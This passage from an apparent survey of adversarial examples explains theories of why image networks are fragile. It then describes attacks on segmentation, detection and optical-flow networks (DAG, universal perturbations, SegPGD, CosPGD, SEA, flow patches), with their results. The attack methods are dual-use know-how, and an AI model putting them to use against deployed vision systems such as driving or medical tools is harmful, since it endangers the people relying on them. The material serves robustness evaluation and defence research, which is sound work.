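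The conclusion depends on images being spread evenly over the sphere. Photographs are not, since a point picked at random from the space of all images looks like static. If photographs of cats and dogs form separate clusters with a wide gap between them, a classifier can put its boundary in the gap, and the property of spheres no longer guarantees that there are errors nearby. The argument would also apply to people, since they make some errors too, but they don't seem to be so easily fooled.

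*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives a geometric explanation that depends on the network. It defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of inputs that the network confidently assigns to that class. For "cat", this set includes images that look like noise to a person. The paper argues that these sets have far more dimensions than the corresponding human ones and therefore lie close to every image. For example, if a flat set through the origin extends in 20 of 3,072 dimensions, a random point at distance 1 from the origin is on average about 0.997 away from the set. If the set extends in 3,000 dimensions, the average distance falls to about 0.15.

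This account predicts that networks with higher-dimensional manifolds will be less robust and that images will lie closer to those manifolds. Both correlations held across 18 networks. They do not show that higher dimension makes a network less robust, because training a network to resist attack could reduce the dimension as a side effect.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the training data. They proposed that photographs contain faint patterns that really do predict the label, and that networks learn them because training rewards any pattern that works. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, restates their definitions. A feature is a function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels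 y of +1 and −1, it is useful if it correlates with the label, and its robust usefulness is

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x + δ) ]

A robust feature still correlates with the correct label when an attacker shifts every image in the worst direction, whereas a non-robust feature is useful only on clean images. For instance, if most cat photographs contained a texture with an amplitude of 2/255, an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 8/255 could erase the texture or add it to a photograph of a dog.

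Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on images whose labels look wrong to a person. They first trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, then perturbed every training image until this classifier assigned it to the next class in the list, and relabelled it as that class. They trained a new classifier on the relabelled images and tested it on clean images with the true labels. It was right 43.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The visible content of the training images was paired with the wrong labels, so the new classifier must have learned something useful from the perturbations.

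The group also ran a control with perturbations made against an adversarially trained network. Such small perturbations don't change that network's predictions, so they should contain few useful patterns. Accuracy fell to 5.8 per cent. When each image received a random target label instead, the control gave 25.2 per cent, which suggests that the perturbations also contained some visible cues. Goh, in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), estimated that such cues could account for an accuracy of at least 23.5 per cent in the random-target variant, compared with the 88 per cent obtained in full. The version that shifts every label by one is less affected by these cues, because relying on the visible content there misleads the learner.

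Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations without such patterns. He attacked one network while requiring ten others, trained for the same task, to keep giving the correct label. Any pattern that predicts the target class should affect all the networks, so this requirement excludes it and leaves only quirks of the attacked network. He then repeated the relabelling experiment. The last two columns of the table show how the newly trained classifier labelled clean images.

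| Perturbation | Fools its own network | Fools a new network | True label given | Next label in the list given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fooled the network they were made for almost every time but rarely fooled other networks, and a new classifier trained on the perturbed images learned nothing about the true classes. Networks therefore have some weaknesses that do not come from predictive patterns in the data.

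Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns. The images were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and one label in ten was wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A deep network trained to fit 99.9 per cent of 10,000 such images, wrong labels included, changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The fully trained network had to change its output steeply around individual images to fit the wrong labels.

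Ilyas and colleagues replied to Nakkiran that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing the other weaknesses would not solve the problem. They also pointed out that networks learned nothing from the perturbations that failed to transfer, which supports their explanation of transfer. That seems a fair reading of the table. Predictive patterns explain the perturbations that PGD normally finds and why networks share them, but a network can be fragile without such patterns.

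Another of their experiments has held up less well. They derived a dataset from the internal representations of robust networks, and networks trained on it in the ordinary way were somewhat robust (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, 2019). *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated the experiment and again found some robustness, but at a perturbation budget of 8/255 robust accuracy was only 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for adversarial training. Filtering the data evidently removes only part of the fragility.

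### Features that share dimensions

The newest explanation concerns how a network stores features. A layer with 500 values can represent 500 features without overlap by giving each a direction at right angles to the others. If few features are active in any one image, the layer can represent many more by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in small artificial networks in 2022 and suggested that it could make networks vulnerable to small perturbations.

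Small changes to overlapping features add up, much as small changes to pixels do. Suppose fifty unrelated features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and an attacker can change every feature by at most 0.1. Changing the target feature directly raises the network's reading of it by 0.1, and the overlaps add another 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, for a total of 0.6. Ordinary images rarely activate so many overlapping features together, so the network performs well unless someone searches for such a combination.

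Gorton and Lewis tested this in networks that squeeze 100 input features into 20 values and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 of these networks, varying how often the input features were active, because networks pack in more features when each is active less often. With perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input's length, the networks that packed in more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip where features were arranged in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. They acknowledge that changing how often features are active also changes the test data, but they expect this to hide the effect rather than create it.

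No method directly measures superposition in a large network. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders described the activity of robust networks more accurately than that of ordinary ones. PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

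In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found a less regular pattern. They estimated the effective number of features from how evenly activity was distributed over an autoencoder's dictionary. On easy two-class tasks, adversarial training increased this number, at most doubling it. On ten-class tasks, it often reduced the number, by up to 60 per cent. Wider networks tended to gain features, and narrow ones to lose them. If superposition were the main source of fragility, more robust networks should have less of it in every case. However, the two groups used different measures, both of which depend on how well the autoencoder works.

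Stevinson and colleagues controlled superposition directly in small linear networks that passed their inputs through a narrow layer and then picked the class with the most evidence. PGD's perturbations matched the directions their theory predicted, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. In a linear network, however, the predicted direction is the gradient whether or not features overlap, so the match is weaker evidence for superposition than it appears. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also notes that the formula alone does not identify superposition as the cause.

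When the layer was wide enough to give every class its own direction, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer. Whether an attack on one network also worked on another depended on whether the two arranged their features alike. Correlations in the training data forced different networks into similar arrangements, and the transfer rate rose from 5 per cent with uncorrelated inputs to 98 per cent with the most strongly correlated ones.

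The group then inserted narrow layers into vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches. They used the final layer's weights to predict how an attack would shift the scores of classes it was not aimed at. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.89 when only two values fed the ten class scores, and 0.16 when ten did. Some of this follows from the design, since two values can't move one score without moving others. According to the survey, the transformers' robust accuracy stayed low and roughly flat as the inserted layer was made narrower. Reducing the overlap therefore did little to protect them, so something else must also make them fragile. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and the survey describes its importance in ordinary deep networks as unresolved.

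### What the explanations predict for image outputs

Layers can amplify a perturbation whether the network outputs a label or an image. The bound of Szegedy and colleagues applies to any output vector, so it can be just as large for a network that returns an image. As with a classifier, a large bound is only weak evidence that the network is unstable.

The linear explanation changes more when the output is an image. A perturbation can align completely with the single weighted sum that gives a classifier's score, but it usually can't align with all the weighted sums in an image output, which has one for every pixel. For small changes we can treat the network as a matrix. It multiplies the length of the worst perturbation by its largest singular value, and typically multiplies the length of random noise by the root mean square of all its singular values. These two factors are equal if the matrix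 stretches every direction equally, but the first is √n times the second if the matrix responds to only one direction, as a single score does. If no input pixel changes by more than ε, a filter that replaces each pixel with the average of nine neighbours changes no output pixel by more than ε, however large the image is. High dimension alone is therefore no reason to expect unstable image outputs. Where a matrix does stretch a few directions strongly, a classical linear method with that matrix is as vulnerable to small perturbations as a network.

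Reconstruction has no decision boundary, so arguments about boundaries apply only once one is defined, such as a PSNR below which a reconstruction counts as a failure. Most inputs may then lie close to a failure, but if the output changes slowly with the input, that failure is only slightly worse than the successes next to it. A small perturbation can make a reconstruction much worse only if the reconstruction map has a large Lipschitz constant.

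If the account based on predictive patterns is right, a reconstruction network may learn that a faint trace in the measurements usually accompanies a certain structure. An attacker who alters the trace could make the network draw the structure or leave it out. The false detail would look realistic, and networks trained on similar scans would tend to make the same mistake. Training against perturbations should then make the network lose some faint but genuine details.

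Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, observed such a loss in a small artificial network that reconstructs its input. The inputs had 30 strong features with an amplitude of 6 and 70 weak ones with an amplitude of 0.2. After adversarial training, the network ignored all 70 weak features and no others at each of the four activity levels tested. After ordinary training, it kept all the weak features at two of those levels. The design made this outcome likely, because the attack budget, a tenth of the average input's length, was roughly 1, about five times the largest value a weak feature could take.

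Superposition should make a network that outputs images more fragile the more tightly its inner layers compress the image. Gorton and Lewis's artificial networks return a reconstruction instead of a label, so the mechanism doesn't need a decision boundary. But the trained image networks in all these studies of superposition were classifiers, and the prediction hasn't been tested on networks that restore photographs or reconstruct scans.

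## Perturbing segmentation and object detection

Segmentation produces an output as large as an image, as reconstruction does, but it classifies each pixel, so every pixel has its own decision boundary. An attacker who wants to ruin the whole output has to push 100,000 or more decisions across their boundaries with a single perturbation. Object detection, which returns labelled boxes around objects, poses the same problem with candidate boxes in place of pixels. Some early attacks handled these competing decisions badly, and researchers who relied on them wrongly concluded that several networks were robust.

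### Many targets in one image

Xie and colleagues called their 2017 attack Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). For each image, they paired every class with a randomly chosen wrong class. If t₁ to t_N are the targets (pixels or boxes), l_n is the correct label of target n and l′_n its assigned wrong label, the attack minimises

Σₙ [ score of lₙ at tₙ − score of l′ₙ at tₙ ]

Each term is the correct label's score minus the wrong label's score. In each round, DAG drops the targets that the network already gets wrong, computes the gradient for the rest, and takes a step that changes no pixel value by more than half a brightness level. It stops when the network gets every target wrong, or after 200 rounds for segmentation and 150 for detection. DAG took an average of 32 rounds for a segmentation network built on AlexNet and 54 for one built on VGG-16, a deeper classifier.

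Xie and colleagues attacked the detector Faster R-CNN, which first proposes candidate boxes and then classifies each one. Perturbing the image also changes the proposals, so a network that mislabels all the old boxes may still label the new ones correctly. To reduce this problem, they changed the proposal stage, which normally discards a box if it overlaps a higher-scoring one by more than 70 per cent. They raised this threshold to 90 per cent, which increased the number of candidates from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. Most new boxes were then only a few pixels away from one that the attack had targeted, and the network usually mislabelled them too.

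The attack reduced the mean intersection over union (IoU) of the VGG-based segmentation network from 65.5 to 4.1 per cent. For a Faster R-CNN built on the same classifier, mean average precision, which is high when a detector finds most objects with few false alarms, fell from 69.1 to 5.9 per cent. The perturbations had a root mean square size of at most 0.003 on the 0–1 scale, less than one brightness level. Shuffling the rows and columns of each perturbation returned the segmentation score to 65.5 per cent, which showed that, as with classifiers, the damage came from the arrangement of the changes and not from their size.

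### Imposing a chosen scene

An attacker can also choose which wrong output the network produces. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) searched for two kinds of universal pattern, which work on any image. One made the network return the same street-scene segmentation regardless of the input. The other removed pedestrians from the segmentation and left the rest unchanged.

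It wasn't obvious that such patterns would exist, because neighbouring output pixels depend on largely the same region of the input, so an attacker can't choose a separate perturbation for each. The group used Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs from car-mounted cameras. They computed the gradient on each training image, averaged the results, and took 60 small steps. They then tested the patterns on images they hadn't used in the search.

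| ε (brightness levels) | Pixels matching the imposed scene | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Other pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

Some of the agreement in the second column would probably occur without an attack, since most street scenes have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides. But that can hardly account for agreement of 91 per cent, and the pedestrian results don't depend on it.

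Pedestrians occupy few pixels, so an unweighted loss depends mostly on whether the background keeps its labels. With that loss, the pattern hid only 41 per cent of the pedestrian pixels. Metzen and colleagues reached 92 per cent by giving the pedestrian pixels a weight of 0.9999 and the background 0.0001. They also noticed that raising the network's confidence in one pixel's target label may lower its confidence in another's. They therefore ignored any pixel to which the network already assigned the target label with a confidence above 75 per cent.

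The pattern for the fixed scene also worked on CamVid, another street dataset, where 78 per cent of pixels took the imposed label. On a different network, PSPNet, it cut the mean IoU from 75.8 to 8.8 per cent but largely failed to impose the scene, with which the output overlapped by only 9.5 per cent. The attack also requires altering the digital image, and the group did not test it with physical objects in front of a camera.

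### What carried over from classifiers

Perturbations made for one classifier often fool another. Xie and colleagues found that transfer between segmentation networks depended heavily on the underlying classifier. The table gives mean IoU in per cent.

| Perturbation made for | AlexNet-based | VGG-based | VGG-based, more training images | DeepLab, VGG | DeepLab, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
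| None | 48.04 | 65.49 | 67.09 | 70.72 | 76.11 |
| AlexNet-based | 3.98 | 64.82 | 66.54 | 70.18 | 75.45 |
| VGG-based | 46.21 | 4.09 | 16.36 | 45.16 | 73.98 |
| Both, added together | 4.83 | 4.23 | 17.59 | 43.95 | 73.26 |

A perturbation made for the VGG-based network seriously degraded other networks built on VGG but hardly affected the rest. It even lowered the score of a VGG-based object detector from 68.9 to 56.3 per cent, so a shared classifier mattered more than a shared task. The weak transfer to other networks may be partly due to the attack, DAG, which stops working on a pixel as soon as its label is wrong. Its perturbations therefore only just succeed, and perturbations of this kind had also transferred weakly between classifiers.

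In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Arnab, Miksik and Torr compared eight architectures on Cityscapes and on Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. They divided each network's IoU under attack by its IoU on clean images, because clean accuracy varied between networks. Even changing pixel values by at most a quarter of a brightness level, which is usually lost when the values are rounded to save the image, reduced every network's score by at least 9 per cent.

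Networks built on ResNet, in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past it, were generally more robust than those built on VGG. The number of weights mattered less than research on classifiers had suggested. E-Net, a network for small devices, was about as robust as Dilated-Net, which has 341 times as many weights. PSPNet was the most accurate network on clean VOC images, but DeepLab v2 kept a higher score under attack.

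DeepLab v2 processes each image at 50, 75 and 100 per cent of full resolution and keeps the most confident prediction for each pixel. Arnab and colleagues suspected that a perturbation made at one scale would lose its effect at another. They tested this with an iterated attack that pushed each pixel's prediction towards its least likely class while changing pixel values by at most 8 levels. A perturbation made at half resolution cut the half-resolution version to 18 per cent of its clean score but left the full-resolution version unharmed. One made for all three scales cut the combined network to 21.5 per cent, compared with 15.5 per cent for the full-resolution version under its own attack. Multiscale processing therefore gave good protection against attacks that did not account for it, but only slight protection against an attack designed for all three scales.

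Altering the image before segmentation gave a similar result. The group tried JPEG compression, blurring, random colour changes and conversion to grey, and each made existing perturbations much less harmful. They then gave the attacker knowledge of the defence, an approach that had already defeated defences for classifiers. The new attack averaged the gradient over ten random versions of the alteration. If the alteration had no usable gradient, as with JPEG, the attack treated it as if it changed nothing. Compression and blurring helped only marginally against this attack, and the colour changes did not help.

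Some segmentation networks end with a conditional random field, which encourages similar neighbouring pixels to share a label. Arnab and colleagues found that this step increased robustness to untargeted attacks, much as defences that hide a network's gradient do. This is weak evidence of real robustness, because early work on malicious PDF files had already overcome a hidden gradient by using a better search.

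### Two pixels and one budget

The usual way to adapt PGD to segmentation is to sum the cross-entropy loss over all pixels. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. It has no upper limit, so a pixel that is already misclassified can keep increasing the total.

A made-up example with two pixels and two classes shows the problem. A pixel's margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other, so the pixel is classified correctly when its margin is positive. The first pixel has a margin of −6, so it is already misclassified, and the second has a margin of 3. The attacker can change one input value by any amount d between −4 and 4, which changes the margins to −6 − d and 3 + d.

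| Change d | Margin of first pixel | Margin of second pixel | Pixels wrong | Summed cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 3.44 |
| 0 | −6 | 3 | 1 | 6.05 |
| +4 | −10 | 7 | 1 | 10.00 |

With two classes, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin has size 1 − p. This is 0.998 for the first pixel and 0.047 for the second, so the first pixel counts about 21 times as much. PGD therefore brightens the input, which makes the first pixel even more wrong and leaves the second correct. Darkening by 4 would have made both wrong. More steps would not help, because PGD has already maximized the summed loss, and the problem is that this sum is a poor measure of the damage. A classifier has only one label to change, so a higher loss generally brings the attacker closer to success.

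Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, split the sum into correct and wrong pixels and weighted the two parts differently:

(1 − λ) · (loss of correct pixels) + λ · (loss of wrong pixels), with λ = (t − 1) / 2T

Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. At the first step λ is zero, so only the second pixel in our example counts and the attack darkens the input. The weights then gradually become more equal. Gu and colleagues tried keeping λ at zero, which they regard as DAG's rule, but this worked less well because pixels that the attack ignores can return to their correct labels.

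Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, objected to the sharp division between correct and wrong pixels. The weight jumps whenever a pixel's label changes, which can make the search fluctuate, and the benefit of the weighting fades as λ approaches one half. Their attack gives each pixel a continuous weight, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. One vector contains the network's class probabilities, and the other has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. In our example, the weights are about 0.0025 for the first pixel and 0.999 for the second. The attack darkens the input, and the weighted sum is highest at d = −4, where both pixels are wrong.

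Agnihotri and colleagues ran 100 steps each of PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD on VOC against an ordinarily trained DeepLabV3 network, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. PGD reduced mean IoU to 6.79 per cent, SegPGD to 2.69 per cent, and CosPGD to almost zero. PGD and SegPGD tended to make the network label most of an image as one of the classes already present in it, so the region that belonged to that class was still labelled correctly.

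*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) reported the opposite ranking. It ran both attacks for 300 steps on six networks with three perturbation budgets each, and SegPGD left fewer correctly classified pixels than CosPGD in all 18 cases. Which attack is stronger evidently depends on the network and the settings, so neither is a safe test by itself.

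Croce and colleagues proposed three further losses. The first is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between the predicted and correct distributions, whose slope shrinks to zero as a pixel becomes confidently wrong. The second is cross-entropy with the wrong pixels left out. The third also divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class, because mean IoU gives every class equal weight, however small. Mean IoU is hard to attack directly because researchers usually compute it over the whole test set, not image by image. The group instead used the fact that a class's IoU can't exceed the share of its pixels that the network gets right:

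TP / (TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP / (TP + FN)

TP is the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to the class, FP the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN the number it misses. Averaging the right-hand side over classes gives an upper bound on mean IoU that an attacker can lower one image at a time. On one robust network, this third loss left more pixels correct than the second (36.9 against 31.5 per cent) but reduced mean IoU further (to 6.7 per cent, against 10.3 per cent).

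The search sometimes got stuck whichever loss Croce and colleagues used, so they also changed the search itself. They started with a limit of twice the permitted perturbation size, then reduced it to one and a half times, and finally to the permitted size, bringing the perturbation back within the new limit each time. In nearly every case, this worked better than running the same number of steps with a fixed limit.

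### Claims of robustness that fell

DDC-AT, the first attempt to make a segmentation network robust by adversarial training, at first looked fairly successful. Gu and colleagues attacked a PSPNet trained with DDC-AT on VOC, using increasing numbers of PGD steps, and Croce and colleagues later tested it with stronger attacks. All the attacks had a budget of 8/255, and the network's mean IoU on clean images was about 76 per cent.

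| Attack | Steps | Mean IoU left |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 28.46% |
| PGD | 20 | 19.03% |
| PGD | 40 | 14.30% |
| PGD | 100 | 10.51% |
| CosPGD | 300 | 3.2% |
| SegPGD | 300 | 1.3% |
| Ensemble of Croce and colleagues | 3 × 300 | 0.0% |

The ensemble, called SEA, runs one attack with each of the three new losses and keeps the most damaging results. It takes three times as many steps as CosPGD or SegPGD, but the extra steps don't explain the difference, since each of the three attacks alone reduced the score to 0.0 per cent in 300 steps.

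An attack with too few steps can rank networks' robustness in the wrong order. On Cityscapes, Gu and colleagues compared DDC-AT with a PSPNet trained on three-step PGD attacks. After ten steps of PGD, the second network had the higher mean IoU, at 28.8 per cent against 24.4. After 100 steps, it had fallen to 4.0 per cent, while DDC-AT was at 13.0. The comparison of architectures by Arnab and colleagues needs the same caution, because their iterated attack took only ten steps at a budget of 8 levels. On Cityscapes, single-step FGSM did more damage than their iterated attack at large budgets. This may be partly because the iterated attack aimed for each pixel's least likely class, which is harder than causing any error, but it probably also failed to find the strongest perturbations.

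Croce and colleagues found overestimates on other networks too. The next table gives the percentage of pixels still classified correctly. ADE20K is a harder dataset of varied scenes.

| Dataset and training | Budget | Clean | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ordinary | 1/255 | 93.4 | 17.2 | 12.9 | 4.9 |
| VOC, DDC-AT | 2/255 | 92.8 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| ADE20K, two-step adversarial training | 1/255 | 73.4 | 18.3 | 9.9 | 0.8 |
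| VOC, their own robust training | 8/255 | 92.7 | 77.8 | 74.2 | 71.7 |
| VOC, their own robust training | 12/255 | 92.7 | 56.6 | 45.3 | 28.1 |

DDC-AT gave no real protection even at a quarter of the usual perturbation budget. The group's own network, which started from a classifier that resisted attack, kept most of its accuracy at 8/255, so segmentation networks can be made considerably more robust. At 12/255, testing it with SegPGD would have overstated its accuracy by 17 percentage points, and testing it with CosPGD would have overstated it by 28.

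Gu and colleagues had reported a mean IoU of 17.0 per cent at 8/255 for a network trained on SegPGD attacks. Croce and colleagues could not run SEA on the network because it was not public, so the result remains unchecked. SEA's three attacks all follow gradients, so it may overestimate the robustness of a defence that hides its gradients. Croce and colleagues recommend adding a strong attack that needs no gradients, but they did not build one.

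They also criticised the common practice of leaving background pixels out of the score. A real perturbation affects the whole image, and false objects in the background can be as harmful as missing ones. Their networks therefore treat background as a class like any other.

### Newer benchmarks and promptable models

Most of these tests used networks from before 2023 and only a few architectures. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) evaluates segmentation and detection in a common framework, across many architectures and datasets. It measures robustness both to attacks and to images unlike the training data, which earlier benchmarks had tested separately. Its segmentation attacks are SegPGD and CosPGD. SEA found lower robustness in networks that had looked robust under these two attacks, so the benchmark's segmentation results under attack are best read as upper limits on robustness.

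Detection is harder to standardise because, according to the benchmark paper, existing attacks may need adapting to each architecture. DAG, for example, needs the list of candidate boxes that Faster R-CNN produces. A detector that predicts its boxes directly has no such list, so the attacker has to define the targets differently, which makes it less clear that two detectors have faced equally strong attacks.

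Segment Anything, a model released in 2023, changes the problem again. A user clicks on a point or draws a box, and the model outlines the object there without naming its class. Agnihotri and colleagues included it among the models they attacked. For each prompt, the output is a yes-or-no decision at every pixel, so the attacker can still add up a loss over pixels, and the competition between them remains. But an attacker who perturbs the image in advance doesn't know where the user will click. The perturbation has to work for many prompts q at once:

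maximise the average over q of L(f(x + δ, q), t_q) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here t_q is the correct outline for prompt q. Metzen and colleagues averaged over images in a similar way, and Arnab and colleagues over random alterations. In Segment Anything, a large network encodes the image once, before any prompt arrives, and a much smaller one combines this encoding with the prompt. An attacker can therefore also try to distort the encoding itself, without guessing any prompts. A test that attacks only one click and then scores the model on that click gives little information about the model's performance on other clicks.

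In medical segmentation, the object of interest is often very small. Suppose a tumour covers 400 pixels of a 512-by-512-pixel scan. A perturbation that makes the network miss the whole tumour, and changes nothing else, leaves 99.85 per cent of the pixels correct. Mean IoU over the two classes falls to about 50 per cent, so it is a much better measure of the failure. An attack on the plain sum of pixel losses would mostly target the background, so its failure to remove the tumour would not show that the network was robust. If the tumour and background had the same proportions in the training data, the class-balanced loss of Croce and colleagues would give each tumour pixel about 650 times the weight of a background pixel.

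## Perturbing optical flow, depth estimation and image restoration

Since 2019 researchers have found small perturbations that ruin the outputs of networks that estimate motion or depth, or sharpen photographs. These networks return continuous values rather than labels, so they would be much harder to damage than classifiers if fragility came only from decision boundaries at the output.

### Measuring damage without a wrong label

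Optical flow is the apparent motion of each pixel between two video frames. The output is a field of arrows, one per pixel, and the usual score is the endpoint error, the average distance in pixels between the tips of the predicted and true arrows. An attacker can try to maximise this error. Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, prefer to measure how far the prediction moves from the one the network made before the attack:

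average over pixels of ‖f(I + δ) − f(I)‖, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here I stands for the two frames and f for the network. The two measures can disagree. Suppose a pixel really moves 3 pixels to the right, and the network predicts 5 before the attack and 1 after it. The endpoint error is 2 pixels both times, although the prediction has changed by 4. Schmalfuss and colleagues add that altering the frames changes the true motion between them, usually in an unknown way. An attacker can also choose a false output in advance and measure how close the network's prediction comes to it.

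### Patches that spoil the motion field

Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Optical Flow*, made the first attack on flow networks. They pasted a small, colourful disc into both frames at the same place, and trained its pattern to reverse the direction of the estimated motion. The disc is plainly visible, so this perturbation is small only in the number of pixels it changes. They tested it on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, with these endpoint errors:

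| Network | No patch | Patch of 25 pixels (0.1% of image) | Patch of 153 pixels (4.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 14.56 | 29.07 | 95.32 |
| FlowNet2 | 11.90 | 17.04 | 59.58 |
| SpyNet | 20.26 | 20.59 | 21.00 |
| PWC-Net | 11.03 | 11.37 | 12.52 |
| Back2Future | 17.49 | 18.04 | 18.43 |

In FlowNetC, the errors spread far beyond the patch. Ranjan and colleagues blamed the encoder-decoder design of the first two networks, which compress the frames to a coarse representation and then expand it. The other three refine a coarse estimate step by step.

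A patch trained on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net only slightly changed the error of two classical methods. LDOF's error went from 9.20 to 9.17 and EpicFlow's from 4.52 to 4.66. This is only weak evidence that classical methods are stable, because the patch was not optimised against them. The patch also left PWC-Net unharmed, even though it was trained on that network.

In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021) found that Ranjan and colleagues had incorrectly scaled the inputs to FlowNetC and FlowNet2 in these experiments, departing from the scaling the networks' developers used in training. With the correct scaling, a 153-pixel patch at the worst position raised FlowNetC's error to 52 instead of 197, and FlowNet2's to 13 instead of 43. FlowNetC was still fragile, but FlowNet2 looked fairly robust.

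The encoder-decoder explanation also failed, because FlowNetS has that design and resisted the patch. FlowNetS lacks FlowNetC's correlation layer, which compares features at each position in the first frame with features at nearby positions in the second. FlowNetC computes each of these features from a window of only 31 by 31 pixels. If a window contains only stripes that repeat every four pixels, it matches equally well at shifts of 0, 4 and 8 pixels, and later layers spread the false matches into the surrounding area. This is the long-known aperture problem. A larger window includes some of the image outside the patch, which resolves the ambiguity. The windows are 106 pixels wide in RAFT, a more accurate network, and 631 in PWC-Net.

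To check the explanation, Schrodi and colleagues replaced the output of FlowNetC's correlation layer with the values it gave for a patch of plain noise. The error under attack fell from 25.95 to 12.67. Replacing the branch that bypasses the layer did not help. They also drew a disc of black and white stripes by hand, without optimisation. The table gives endpoint errors for patches of 102 pixels at the worst position.

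| Network | No patch | Optimised patch | Hand-drawn stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.50 | 52.66 | 46.12 |
| FlowNetS | 14.33 | 17.35 | 20.10 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.07 | 12.40 | 21.63 |
| SpyNet | 24.26 | 27.47 | 27.46 |
| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 18.08 | 16.87 |
| RAFT | 5.86 | 8.48 | 8.69 |

The stripes degraded FlowNetC nearly as much as the optimised patch did. They degraded FlowNet2 far more than the patch did, so the optimisation had not found the most damaging pattern for that network.

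Finally, the group changed the suspected part, the small-window encoder. In a version of FlowNetC with a window of 103 pixels and a better training procedure, the stripes raised the error only from 9.95 to 13.08. Giving RAFT the small-window encoder of FlowNetC and removing its separate context encoder raised its error under attack from 8.69 to 19.12. This is unusually good evidence about the cause, because the group could both remove the weakness and add it to a network that didn't have it. *Detection Defenses* (2023) later found the same contrast. RAFT and two other accurate networks treated the patch as a motionless object, while FlowNetC's whole flow field deteriorated.

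### Changing every pixel slightly

Robustness to patches was a poor predictor of robustness to faint changes across the whole image. Schrodi and colleagues could make flow networks output almost any motion field, including one shaped like the number 42, by changing pixel values by at most 0.02 on the 0–1 scale, or about five brightness levels.

Schmalfuss and colleagues built a stronger attack that limits the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation and searches with L-BFGS, the same family of optimiser that Szegedy's group used in 2013. They allowed a root mean square change of 0.5 per cent of the colour range, a little over one brightness level, and tried to make RAFT predict no motion. The average length of RAFT's flow vectors fell from 32.37 pixels to 3.54.

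The perturbation has to be made for the particular frames. In a slightly weaker variant of the attack, perturbations made for individual frame pairs left RAFT's flow vectors 3.76 pixels long on average, compared with 28.88 pixels for a universal perturbation. Schrodi and colleagues also found that faint universal perturbations did little harm, and concluded that flow networks are safe as long as attackers have no access to the image stream. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) challenges that conclusion. Its method is to prepare many adversarial patterns in advance and display them in the physical scene in real time, which the paper says allows targeted attacks without modifying the victim's system.

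Schmalfuss and colleagues ranked five networks by accuracy and by robustness, and the two rankings were roughly reversed. RAFT and the related GMA were the most accurate, and their predictions changed most under attack, while SpyNet was the least accurate and its predictions changed least. The choice of target may explain part of this contrast. An attack that aims for zero motion can't usefully change a flow vector by more than its own length, and SpyNet's vectors seem to have been much shorter before the attack, since under a universal perturbation they averaged about 15 pixels, against 29 for RAFT. But the attack on individual frame pairs also left SpyNet with a larger share of its original motion, so SpyNet was probably more robust even after allowing for its shorter vectors.

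### Depth from one image or two

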